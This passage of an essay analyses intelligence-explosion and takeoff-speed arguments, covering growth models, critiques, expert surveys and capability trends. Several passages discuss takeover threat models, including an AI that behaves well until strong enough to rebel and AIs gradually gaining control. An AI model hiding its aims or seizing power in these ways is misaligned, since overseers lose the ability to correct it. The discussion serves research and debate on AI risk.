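The intelligence explosion is a premise in these works. The same abstract begins by saying that once artificial agents can improve themselves further, they "may far surpass human intelligence". It then argues that the first agent's reasoning about its successors has to be reliable. Soares and Fallenstein mention Good's intelligence explosion in a footnote to their research agenda and cite Bostrom for the view that one is especially likely if an AI can acquire more hardware, improve its software or design new hardware. In the main text they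 say that the research should be useful whether smarter-than-human systems arrive in ten years or a hundred, which leaves open how fast those systems improve after they arrive.

The premise makes the research more urgent. If an AI took ten minutes rather than ten years to produce each successor, people wouldn't have time to study every version before allowing the next, and would have to rely on the AI's own judgment. This fits the defenders' account of the theory as preparation but doesn't prove it, because a theory can influence its authors in ways they don't record in an introduction.

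Christiano understood this mathematics well enough to help refine the tiling work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and he still rejected sudden emergence.

Soares and Fallenstein's one conclusion about ideal agents that bears on takeoff is that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. An agent that reasons well about its goals therefore has a motive to become more capable. But we can infer very little from that motive about how soon the agent will succeed, just as we can infer very little about how soon people will become rich from how strongly they want to.

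### Returns per round

Predicting speed requires knowing how much each round of improvement contributes to the next and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky represented the first quantity by the factor *k*, a term borrowed from the physics of nuclear reactors.

Suppose the first round of AI improving AI adds 1 unit of capability, and each later round adds *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2 units. If *k* is 1, the total after 20 rounds is 20 units. If *k* is 1.2, the total after 20 rounds is about 187 units, and the last round adds about 32.

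These figures don't determine how long the process takes. Twenty rounds of six months each take ten years. If the first round takes six months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last, all twenty take about two and a half years, and the twentieth takes less than three days. The total gain is 187 units in both cases.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. The pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. Most neutrons, called "prompt" neutrons, appear immediately when an atom splits, but about 0.6 percent emerge later, as the products break down. Prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the delayed ones arrived. If prompt neutrons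 alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the returns per round would have been the same, but the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

Yudkowsky used this distinction to describe three possible futures. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because problems get harder much faster than AI gets better. He imagined an AI that does *w* units of work on improving itself and gains only log(*w*) units in return. If *w* is one million and the logarithm is base 2, the gain is about 20 units. Using those 20 units for further self-improvement raises the gain by only about 0.00003.

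In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and the whole world economy speeds up, which is roughly how Yudkowsky understood Hanson's view. In an "intelligence explosion", prompt *k* is well above 1. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its software or gets more computers, then designs proteins and orders them from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. The AI uses the proteins to build molecular machines, then uses those machines to build faster processors.

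This last scenario assumes that the AI can get large returns without waiting for somebody to build a chip factory. If each round required a factory, the scenario would unfold much more slowly, even with the same *k*. Yudkowsky posed the size of the returns as an open problem, and his main reason for expecting high returns was human evolution. The tiling theorems contain no such quantity, so he could not have calculated it from them.

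### The shape of the curve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles but improvement also becomes twice as hard, the rate stays the same.

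The formula makes no prediction until somebody specifies how the two quantities change. Suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, *I* grows at a rate proportional to itself. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of *I*, the rate is proportional only to the square root of *I*. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to *I*, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve, the rate is proportional to *I* squared. All three cases have the form

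d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*r*,

where *r* is 1, 0.5 or 2 and *c* is a constant.

Take an AI that starts at 1 unit with *c* equal to 0.5 per year. At the start it improves by half a unit a year whatever the value of *r*, but the curves later separate:

| Exponent *r* | Level after 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.6 | 148 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 20 | no value: infinite at 2 years |

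Growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and slower than exponential when *r* is below 1. When *r* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and approaches infinity at a finite date.

A vertical line can still be far in the future. If *c* were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the AI with *r* equal to 2 would reach it in 200 years. Showing that *r* is above 1 therefore shows that growth will accelerate, but not that it will do so this century.

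The early differences are also small. After one year the curves for 0.5 and 1 are only about 6 percent apart, a gap that a rough measure of intelligence might not detect. After ten years the AI on the 0.5 curve is twelve times as capable as the original, while the AI on the 1 curve is nearly 150 times as capable.

### The time each round takes

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this equation makes vertical growth look too easy. The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps to produce the next. But an AI has to finish designing, training or modifying something before the improvement can help. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time.

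If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by then, however fast the gains grow. A rule that makes capability infinite at a finite date in the continuous equation gives doubly exponential growth when each round takes a fixed time, which is still much faster than ordinary exponential growth.

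Ord proves that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- The gains from those rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

The twenty-round example shows why both are necessary. If each round takes 20 percent less time than the last, infinitely many rounds fit into two and a half years. Capability would become infinite by then with *k* at 1 or 1.2, but with *k* at 0.5 those rounds would add only 2 units in total. If every round took six months, even a *k* of 1.2 would give ordinary exponential growth.

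Even if each round is shorter than the last, the total time can grow without limit, as it does when the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. Ord shows that if the rounds shortened slightly faster, with the *n*th taking 1/*n*^1.01 years instead of 1/*n*, a vertical asymptote would be possible even if the gains from each round got smaller. But those times add up to about 100 years, so a technically infinite explosion could take a century.

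Ray Solomonoff made a simple model of this kind in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on them take over the work of improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Solomonoff had also created the theory of ideal prediction that Hutter later extended into AIXI, but his model of the explosion doesn't depend on that theory. It uses only a trend in hardware and the assumption that faster researchers work proportionally faster, so it would work equally well with researchers who were far from ideal.

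Such models can be useful even if no real quantity ever becomes infinite. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run out of food, and a hyperbola might describe AI progress over a large range before something stops it. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might improve the software around it in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. The quick improvements would probably run out if the slower parts stayed the same.

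Suppose rounds start at six months and shorten by 20 percent each time, to a minimum of one month. Twenty rounds then take about three years and one month, compared with two and a half years without the limit. After that, with *k* at 1.2, the monthly gains would grow about ninefold every year. Ord considers a similar course plausible: growth speeds up while AI shortens the rounds, settles into much faster exponential growth, and levels off as AI nears some limit.

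This result weakens the argument for infinite growth much more than it weakens the argument for a dangerous takeoff. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get ten years of progress every year. Yudkowsky had already used the difference between prompt and delayed neutrons to show that the length of a round matters, but Ord shows exactly how that length must change for growth to become vertical.

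Ord also warns against inferring too much from a short period of acceleration. If an AI improves by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the next, and the pattern continues, its growth is faster than exponential but never leads to a vertical asymptote. In the equation with a fixed *r*, faster-than-exponential growth always leads to one. Later growth depends on how far the rounds can shorten and how long the gains last, and a few months of data aren't enough to determine either.

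### Which assumptions do the work

*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, responds to both Chalmers and Bostrom and criticizes the growth assumptions. He argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, economists estimate that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow part of a process can hold back the rest, that physical and economic resources are limited, and that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance.

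The growth equations can account for ideas getting harder to find. In one model that Ord discusses, AI research makes AI software more efficient, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. With a fixed number of chips, the exponent is 1 + λ − β. The value of λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work, while β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. If β is only 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential. Thorstad is therefore right that defenders can't assume constant returns, but an explosion is still possible if the growing number of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty. Whether it does has to be measured, because neither Thorstad's argument nor the theory of ideal agents can settle it.

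His argument from linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about ten, so a program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Ord notes that there may be no fact about which scale is right. This makes it hard to say that intelligence itself has grown either linearly or exponentially.

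Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a fast takeoff. If a six-month round includes five months of thinking and one month of waiting for an experiment, an infinitely fast thinker would still need a month. The speed-up could not exceed sixfold unless the AI could shorten the experiment or do without it. Yudkowsky's idealized agent would look for ways to do so, but they may not exist.

Still, diminishing returns would not rule out a takeoff. If *k* is 0.9, the gains shrink toward zero, but they add up to ten times the first one. If the first gain is large and the rounds are short, that total might give an AI overwhelming influence within a few years. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude.

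The equations also don't specify whether *I* is the intelligence of one program or of all the world's laboratories together. If two projects follow the equation with *r* equal to 2 and *c* equal to 0.5, and one starts at 1.0 and the other at 1.1, then after 1.8 years the leader has reached 110 and its rival only 10. If *r* were 1, both would grow at the same percentage rate, and the leader would stay 10 percent ahead. So a small lead becomes decisive only if the exponent is above 1 and the projects don't share what they learn. Hanson rejected the idea that projects would remain so isolated, and the equation doesn't show that he was wrong.

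The tiling theory doesn't settle this either. Fallenstein and Soares wanted a framework that could describe an AI spread over many computers, with no single part acting as the agent, but their examples concern an agent that examines its own code and proves things about it. They called formal logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code but a poor one for reasoning about the physical world. Somebody who spent years on such examples might come to picture improvement as something an AI does by thinking alone, without waiting for chips, data or experiments. No theorem shows that thinking is enough, so this picture would come from habit.

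Idealized agents can also enter the argument as a description of where an intelligence explosion would end. Ord observes that people sometimes assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence, and then describe the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. But it might stop much earlier, because the AI lacks certain kinds of training data, because neural networks are a poor design, or because silicon chips can't get much better. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn some things and could lose a game if its opponent started with a large enough advantage.

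## Whether belief in sudden takeoff tracked use of agent foundations

Theorizing about idealized agents could have led people to expect a sudden takeoff even if the theory doesn't imply one. If it did, those who worked on the theory should have been more likely to expect a sudden takeoff than similar people who didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares fit this pattern, since both developed the theory and expected AI's abilities to jump, but several other people don't.

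### People who had one without the other

Christiano helped refine the tiling-agents work at MIRI and later became the leading gradualist, so working on the theory did not make him expect sudden emergence. But he thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, so his case could support the suspicion that the theory encourages belief in explosive feedback.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, reaches a fast takeoff without using agent foundations. As the alignment researcher Max Harms points out in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, its forecasters extended the apparently predictable course of AI development and predicted self-improving superhuman AIs that set off an intelligence explosion. People in the scenario have many chances to notice the danger before this happens, so it contains explosive feedback but not sudden emergence.

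Other recent arguments for an explosion start from the supply of research labor. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking that AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Suppose AI does a hundredth as much research as people do, and that ratio grows tenfold every year. After three years, AI would do ten times as much research as people. The paper predicts that growth of this kind will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

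*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which AI systems act as a research workforce and build better AI systems, which enlarge that workforce. The loop could run even if these systems were forgetful and inconsistent, provided they did enough useful research.

Yudkowsky himself began with the trend of computers getting faster. In 1996, years before MIRI had a theory of idealized agents, he asked what would happen once computers took over the research behind that trend. But the recent writers are less independent of him than their arguments suggest. They took up the idea of an intelligence explosion after the early safety researchers had discussed it for decades, and people can more easily find a new argument for a conclusion they already know than for one they have never heard.

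### Byrnes's compact learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects a takeoff about as sudden as the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, but he bases his argument on the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent, but that somebody will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm that will. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

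Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random. The whole brain's design has to fit in the fairly small genome, and evolution did not have time to change much between apes and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack.

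Byrnes uses robots to show how much his view differs from those of other forecasters. Economists expect engineers to do a lot of research before AI can control a new kind of robot. People who expect language models to become general think AI will do that research. Byrnes thinks that research won't be necessary. A person operating an unfamiliar robot improves within hours without anyone redesigning their brain, and he expects the same of future AI.

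Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take about as much hardware as one gaming computer, and that getting it from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research. By his account, *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same improvement. He expects the improvement to take two calendar years at most, and he does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

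This doesn't mean Byrnes expects the algorithm to be easy to find. Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they become useful quickly but have trouble getting far beyond what people already know. A system that doesn't imitate has to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing any useful intellectual work, so most of the difficulty comes before the system does anything impressive.

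The takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't require recursive self-improvement. In Bostrom's formula, the speed of progress is the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises a hundredfold and difficulty rises tenfold, progress becomes ten times as fast, which is roughly how Byrnes understands the forecast in *AI 2027*. He expects a new kind of AI that is much easier to improve. If it were a tenth as difficult to improve, progress would also become ten times as fast, with no extra effort. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI doing AI research, because an AI that was very good at that would already be very good at everything else.

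Byrnes considers an objection in Christiano's style. Before a program reaches human level, developers could make up for its weaknesses by running many copies, running it faster or giving it more hardware. It would then be valuable early and improve gradually. Byrnes replies that a smooth takeoff needs some ingredient that is slow to supply, and its shortage must keep an AI from superintelligence but not from impressive work. He says he can't see what that ingredient would be. His failure to identify one is a weak reason for confidence about an algorithm nobody has found, since its discoverers may run into unforeseen obstacles.

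He also considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He adds that many mathematical proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He expects language models to remain ordinary research aids, like search engines, so he doubts they will find the new algorithm themselves. If they did, the discovery would be part of the gradual automation of research that he contrasts with his own forecast.

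Byrnes and the early seed AI writers share the important premise that a small group could find a compact program that goes from useless to overwhelming. His "core" also resembles the simple theory of intelligence in Ngo's description of realism about rationality. But he thinks the core is a simple way of learning, and he infers that it exists from anatomy and genetics. His argument doesn't need an agent to have consistent preferences or proofs about its successors, and human beings, his only example, have neither. His superintelligence would even start out ignorant of many subjects, and might need to spend a day reading before it could answer a question about cryptocurrency.

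So people can come to expect the "brain in a box" scenario without theorizing about ideal agents. Still, Byrnes presents his forecast as a version of Yudkowsky's and explains it with Bostrom's formula. He may have learned the conclusion from them and then found reasons he preferred.

| | Connection with the theory of idealized agents | Sudden emergence | Explosive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Developed it | Expected | Expected |
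| Soares | Developed it | Expected | Possible, but not necessary |
| Christiano | Contributed to it | Thought unlikely | Expected |
| Hanson | Distrusted untested abstractions | Thought unlikely | Expected across the whole economy |
| Byrnes | Makes no use of it in this argument | Expects | Possible, but not necessary |
| *AI 2027* forecasters | Make no use of it in the scenario | Not in the scenario | Expect |

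Belief in sudden emergence seems to track use of agent foundations most closely, with Yudkowsky and Soares on one side and Hanson on the other, but Christiano and Byrnes don't fit the pattern. Belief in explosive feedback hardly tracks it, because everyone in the table at least takes explosive feedback seriously.

### What researchers say in surveys

Most AI researchers have probably never worked with agent foundations, so their opinions give some idea of how plausible an intelligence explosion looks without it. In the fall of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked a random subset to consider the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to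 the argument, this feedback could make progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 percent chance of being broadly correct. Related questions concerned what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the median answers, with the number of respondents in parentheses:

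| Claim | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years afterward | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years afterward | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years afterward | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
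| AI vastly better than humans 30 years afterward | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

The answers hardly changed in seven years, even though other forecasts did. In 2022, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, but in 2023 they moved that date to 2047. They seem to have treated when such machines would arrive as a separate question from what would happen next.

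Grace and colleagues conclude that the typical respondent did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it substantial credence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats the 20 percent figure as a sign of support for the possibility, though by no means a definitive one. Both readings are fair. An idea that specialists consider 20 percent likely isn't peculiar to one small institute, but most of them don't share the confidence Yudkowsky expressed in 2008.

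These numbers are imprecise. Only 15 percent of the people the researchers contacted took part, and small differences in wording had very large effects. The 50 percent date was 2047 for machines doing every *task* and 2116 for machines doing every *occupation*. More importantly, all five claims in the table are about what happens once human-level AI exists or AI is doing nearly all research. The answers therefore show what respondents thought about explosive feedback, but not whether they expected such AI to arrive suddenly.

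Interviews give a better idea of people's reasons. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But researchers raised doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews, usually citing technical limits such as a shortage of computing power or data. Many participants also thought AI would find it harder to choose good research ideas than to carry them out.

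Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement, and one academic said that raising it at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participants at the companies also said that believers tend to leave academia to work there.

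The 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through professional networks, including an AI alignment training program. They also defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI "resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". This is weaker than what Good or Yudkowsky had in mind, because capabilities that doubled every two years would also be growing exponentially.

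The evaluation organization METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put a more precise question to 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of prediction. They asked how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms. If developers use twice as much computing power and their algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

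The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When the forecasters assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the gap narrowed, with medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. So the two groups disagreed partly about what AI would soon be able to do, which they could learn by watching it. They still disagreed strongly about whether such an acceleration would cause extreme social effects, such as world energy use doubling in a year. These figures are at best suggestive, because there were only 18 participants. A threefold acceleration would also be far gentler than the takeoff Yudkowsky described in 2008.

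### How much this can show about causes

Christiano's case shows that working on the theory did not always lead people to expect sudden emergence, and Byrnes's shows that people could argue for it without the theory. But the theory might still have made the belief more common.

The people compared are also not a random sample. Christiano and Byrnes are interesting because they don't fit the pattern, but a count of everyone who attended MIRI's workshops might include dozens of people who fit it.

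Even a strong correlation could have several explanations. Someone who already expected an AI to rewrite itself overnight had a good reason to study how it could trust its successors. People who found Yudkowsky's forecasts convincing were also more likely to join his institute and adopt its methods. The company researchers in the interviews described a similar effect, saying that believers move to places where their colleagues agree with them.

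*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has the same problem with a different belief. It reports that the AI experts who knew least about safety concepts were also the least worried about a catastrophe. Learning the arguments may have made people worried, or people who were already worried may have been the ones who read them.

A good test would record people's expectations before and after they learned about agent foundations, and compare them with those of similar people who studied something else. None of these surveys measured how much anyone had worked with idealized agents. They are evidence that many people take an intelligence explosion seriously without MIRI's theory, so the theory is less needed to explain the belief, but they don't show what persuaded a few dozen people between 2000 and 2015.

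### The move away from a single seed AI

Belief in a sudden takeoff became less central to arguments about AI risk during the 2010s. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three steps in the argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that depended on a discontinuous jump. Without such a jump, it is hard to see how a single system could get far enough ahead of all the others to take control of the world. People could also learn to align AI by trial and error, and an AI that planned to behave well until it was strong enough to rebel would probably have weaker predecessors that tried the same thing and failed.

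Later writers dropped the sudden jump from their arguments in different ways. Christiano and Grace still worried about alignment, but argued that AIs with the wrong goals could gradually gain influence as companies used them throughout the economy, until human values no longer shaped the future. This requires AIs to become more capable than people, but no AI has to be far ahead of the next best one. Other writers worried more about people misusing AI, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) continues in this direction by distinguishing a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken economic and political institutions until they can't recover.

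In August 2020, 75 researchers at AI safety and governance organizations, including MIRI, answered a survey about which scenarios would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe. Sixty-nine percent said that since their first year in the field, they had lowered their probability for the scenario in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Some of them may have come to think other scenarios were more likely, without changing their minds about the speed of takeoff.

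This could mean that the concern about AI never depended much on a sudden takeoff. A less flattering possibility is that people gave up the premise, kept the conclusion and looked for other reasons to believe it. Adamczewski found it unclear which arguments had motivated people, and noted that the new arguments were generally less detailed.

The conclusions did weaken, which counts against the idea that people kept them unchanged. Christiano and Grace did not insist that the gradual loss of influence amounted to an existential risk, and the dangers unrelated to alignment would rarely be that severe. One reader of Adamczewski's essay also suspected that the field's membership had changed more than its members' views, because people worried about misuse existed in 2010 but had not yet joined the field's discussions. Another pointed out that many who prepared for a discontinuity had never thought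 it likely. A person can reasonably prepare for a sudden takeoff that they consider 10 percent likely.

The argument changed less than the new scenarios suggest. Christiano accepted that progress would be extremely fast once machines surpassed people at designing machines, and the later dispute was mostly about the years before that point. People gave up the assumption that those years would be uneventful.

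### Whether the case for danger needs a sudden takeoff

Yudkowsky and Soares still argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and doesn't defend it. She called this premise "a key plank" of MIRI's earlier arguments.

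Her main example is the book's claim that humanity gets only one chance to align a superintelligence, and will fail because it can't learn from its mistakes. She thinks this assumes that the superintelligence will be so different from existing AIs that people can't learn anything from studying them. She expects people to have more than one chance if AI improves continuously, even fairly fast.

Harms replied that the book's argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. He went through its central claims one by one:

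- Machines can become superintelligent.
- Their minds are alien to us and we don't know how to give them particular values.
- Training an AI to be nice doesn't reliably make it so.
- Almost any AI will want power, because power helps with almost any goal.

None of these depends on how quickly AI improves. Harms adds that the AI in the book's fictional takeover can't improve itself much until after people have lost control, because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to show that their argument works without assuming rapid self-improvement.

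He defends the claim about having one chance by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid about to hit Earth. Engineers' extensive knowledge of spacecraft would help them deflect the asteroid, but they would still have only one chance, because everyone would die if they failed. Similarly, people can practice on weaker AIs for years, but they can't survive a failure with the first AI capable of taking over the world. An AI that knows a takeover would fail also has no reason to attempt one, so it may behave well for reasons that won't apply to its more capable successor.

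Harms was answering an earlier version of the review, in which Collier called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". His list shows that this was too strong. The current version makes a narrower claim about fast takeoff, which is that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. Collier notes that Yudkowsky denies depending on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

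The narrower claim is much harder to answer. Suppose a team would have a 5 percent chance of aligning the first dangerous AI without practice, and ten years of work on slightly weaker systems would raise this to 50 percent. The team would still get only one try, as Harms says, but failure would no longer be nearly certain. The asteroid comparison establishes how bad failure would be, but Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that practice won't help enough.

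A radical discontinuity in capability is only one reason practice might not help. The problem could be so hard that ten years of steady progress would still leave it unsolved, which is how Harms imagines Yudkowsky would answer. Or an AI's abilities could grow smoothly but its behavior could change abruptly when it becomes able to win. So Collier is right that near-certainty requires a further premise, but that premise doesn't have to be a sudden takeoff.

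Another part of the exchange concerns the theory of idealized agents more directly. Collier recalls that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to change drastically while it was rapidly improving itself, and she takes this to be a danger of takeoff. In an online discussion of her review, a defender of MIRI replied that the danger comes from an AI learning to think better, as people routinely do, and exists at any speed. A person may start with their parents' religion, spend thirty years reading philosophy, and end up with values that would horrify their younger self. An AI that spent thirty years revising how it reasons could change just as much.

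A reader of Adamczewski's essay had already made this point, writing that the old worry about whether a self-modifying AI can trust itself "has nothing to do with sudden growth". The tiling theorems support this, since they don't specify how long a rewrite takes. Speed does affect what people can do about the problem, because operators may notice and correct an AI's goals if they drift over thirty years, provided the AI still lets them, but will probably find out too late if the same drift happens over a weekend.

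## Whether AI capability has jumped since 2020

Sudden emergence is a claim about the years before human-level AI, so people can test it without waiting for an intelligence explosion. If the claim is true, those years should bring only narrow systems with limited effects, and then one general system should appear within a few months at most. Christiano instead expected smooth gains, with large effects on the economy years before any AI could take over the world.

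### From village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky often drew two scales of intelligence in his lectures, which he described in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. The first runs from a village idiot to Einstein, which is how intelligence looks in everyday life. The second has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, and continues far to the right. The idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, so Yudkowsky thought they differed only by "engine tweaks", while a chimp's brain differs far more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be much further to the right.

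The essay is about the distance between brain designs and gives no dates. Readers turned it into a forecast by assuming that AI would move along the scale at a fairly even pace. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) used it this way to warn about timelines. If AI needed thirty years to get from mouse to village idiot, and the gap from there to Einstein were a hundredth as wide, AI would cross that gap in under four months.

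That did not happen. In 2025 Yudkowsky wrote that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models GPT-4o and o1. He added that the transition had still taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He confirmed to a reader that his mistake had been about how long it would take.

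Five years is much longer than he had predicted, though it is short compared with 75. In 2008 he said that by a fast takeoff he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. A former MIRI employee recalled understanding him to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within months at most.

Some of his defenders answer that the drawing describes minds correctly and fails only for the kind of AI that people built. A language model learns by imitating human writing, so it quickly reaches roughly an ordinary person's level. It then improves more slowly, because geniuses have written much less for it to imitate. It can also make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge. On this account, an AI that learned as people do might still go from idiot to Einstein very quickly.

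This may be true, but if so, the scale was a poor guide to the AI that came first. The drawing also represents intelligence as a single quantity. A model that can recall more law than any lawyer but loses track of a simple errand has no single position on the line, so nobody can say exactly when it passed the point marked "village idiot".

### The measured record

Researchers have found the most regular trends in how well language models predict text. A model's prediction error, called the loss, falls as developers use more computing power. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss is roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude.

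Abilities may not improve smoothly even when loss does, since nobody can tell from the loss alone when a model will be able to write a working program. METR therefore measures something closer to useful work. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was a few seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and about an hour for the best models of early 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period, and about every four months toward the end.

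Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single capability index. In December 2025 it reported that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year until around April 2024, and by about 15 points a year after that.

That is a change of slope, not a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Seven extra points a year for twenty months adds about 12 points and puts the best models a year and a half ahead of the old trend. AI Impacts requires a jump of at least ten years for even a moderate discontinuity. That is a demanding standard in a field that changes this quickly, because a model even three years ahead of its rivals might give its owner an enormous advantage. But the index doesn't show a three-year lead either.

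Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, seems to show a much more abrupt change. Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025 and reported a best score of 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The starting score was low partly because the test's makers had discarded questions that the leading models of the time could answer.

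Percentages also make steady progress look uneven. If a model starts at 8 percent and its odds of answering correctly rise by 17 percent every month, it scores 33 percent after eleven months and 73 percent after twenty-two. The exam's two reported scores therefore fit steady improvement over the whole period, although two scores aren't enough to establish it.

### Scores that jump when ability does not

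The same problem is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the term for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They collected many tasks, including arithmetic, on which models scored near chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. If abilities often appear this way, a developer might train a slightly larger model and get a far more capable one.

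Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Consider a sum with a ten-digit answer, where a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its errors on different digits are independent, the scores are as follows:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
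|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
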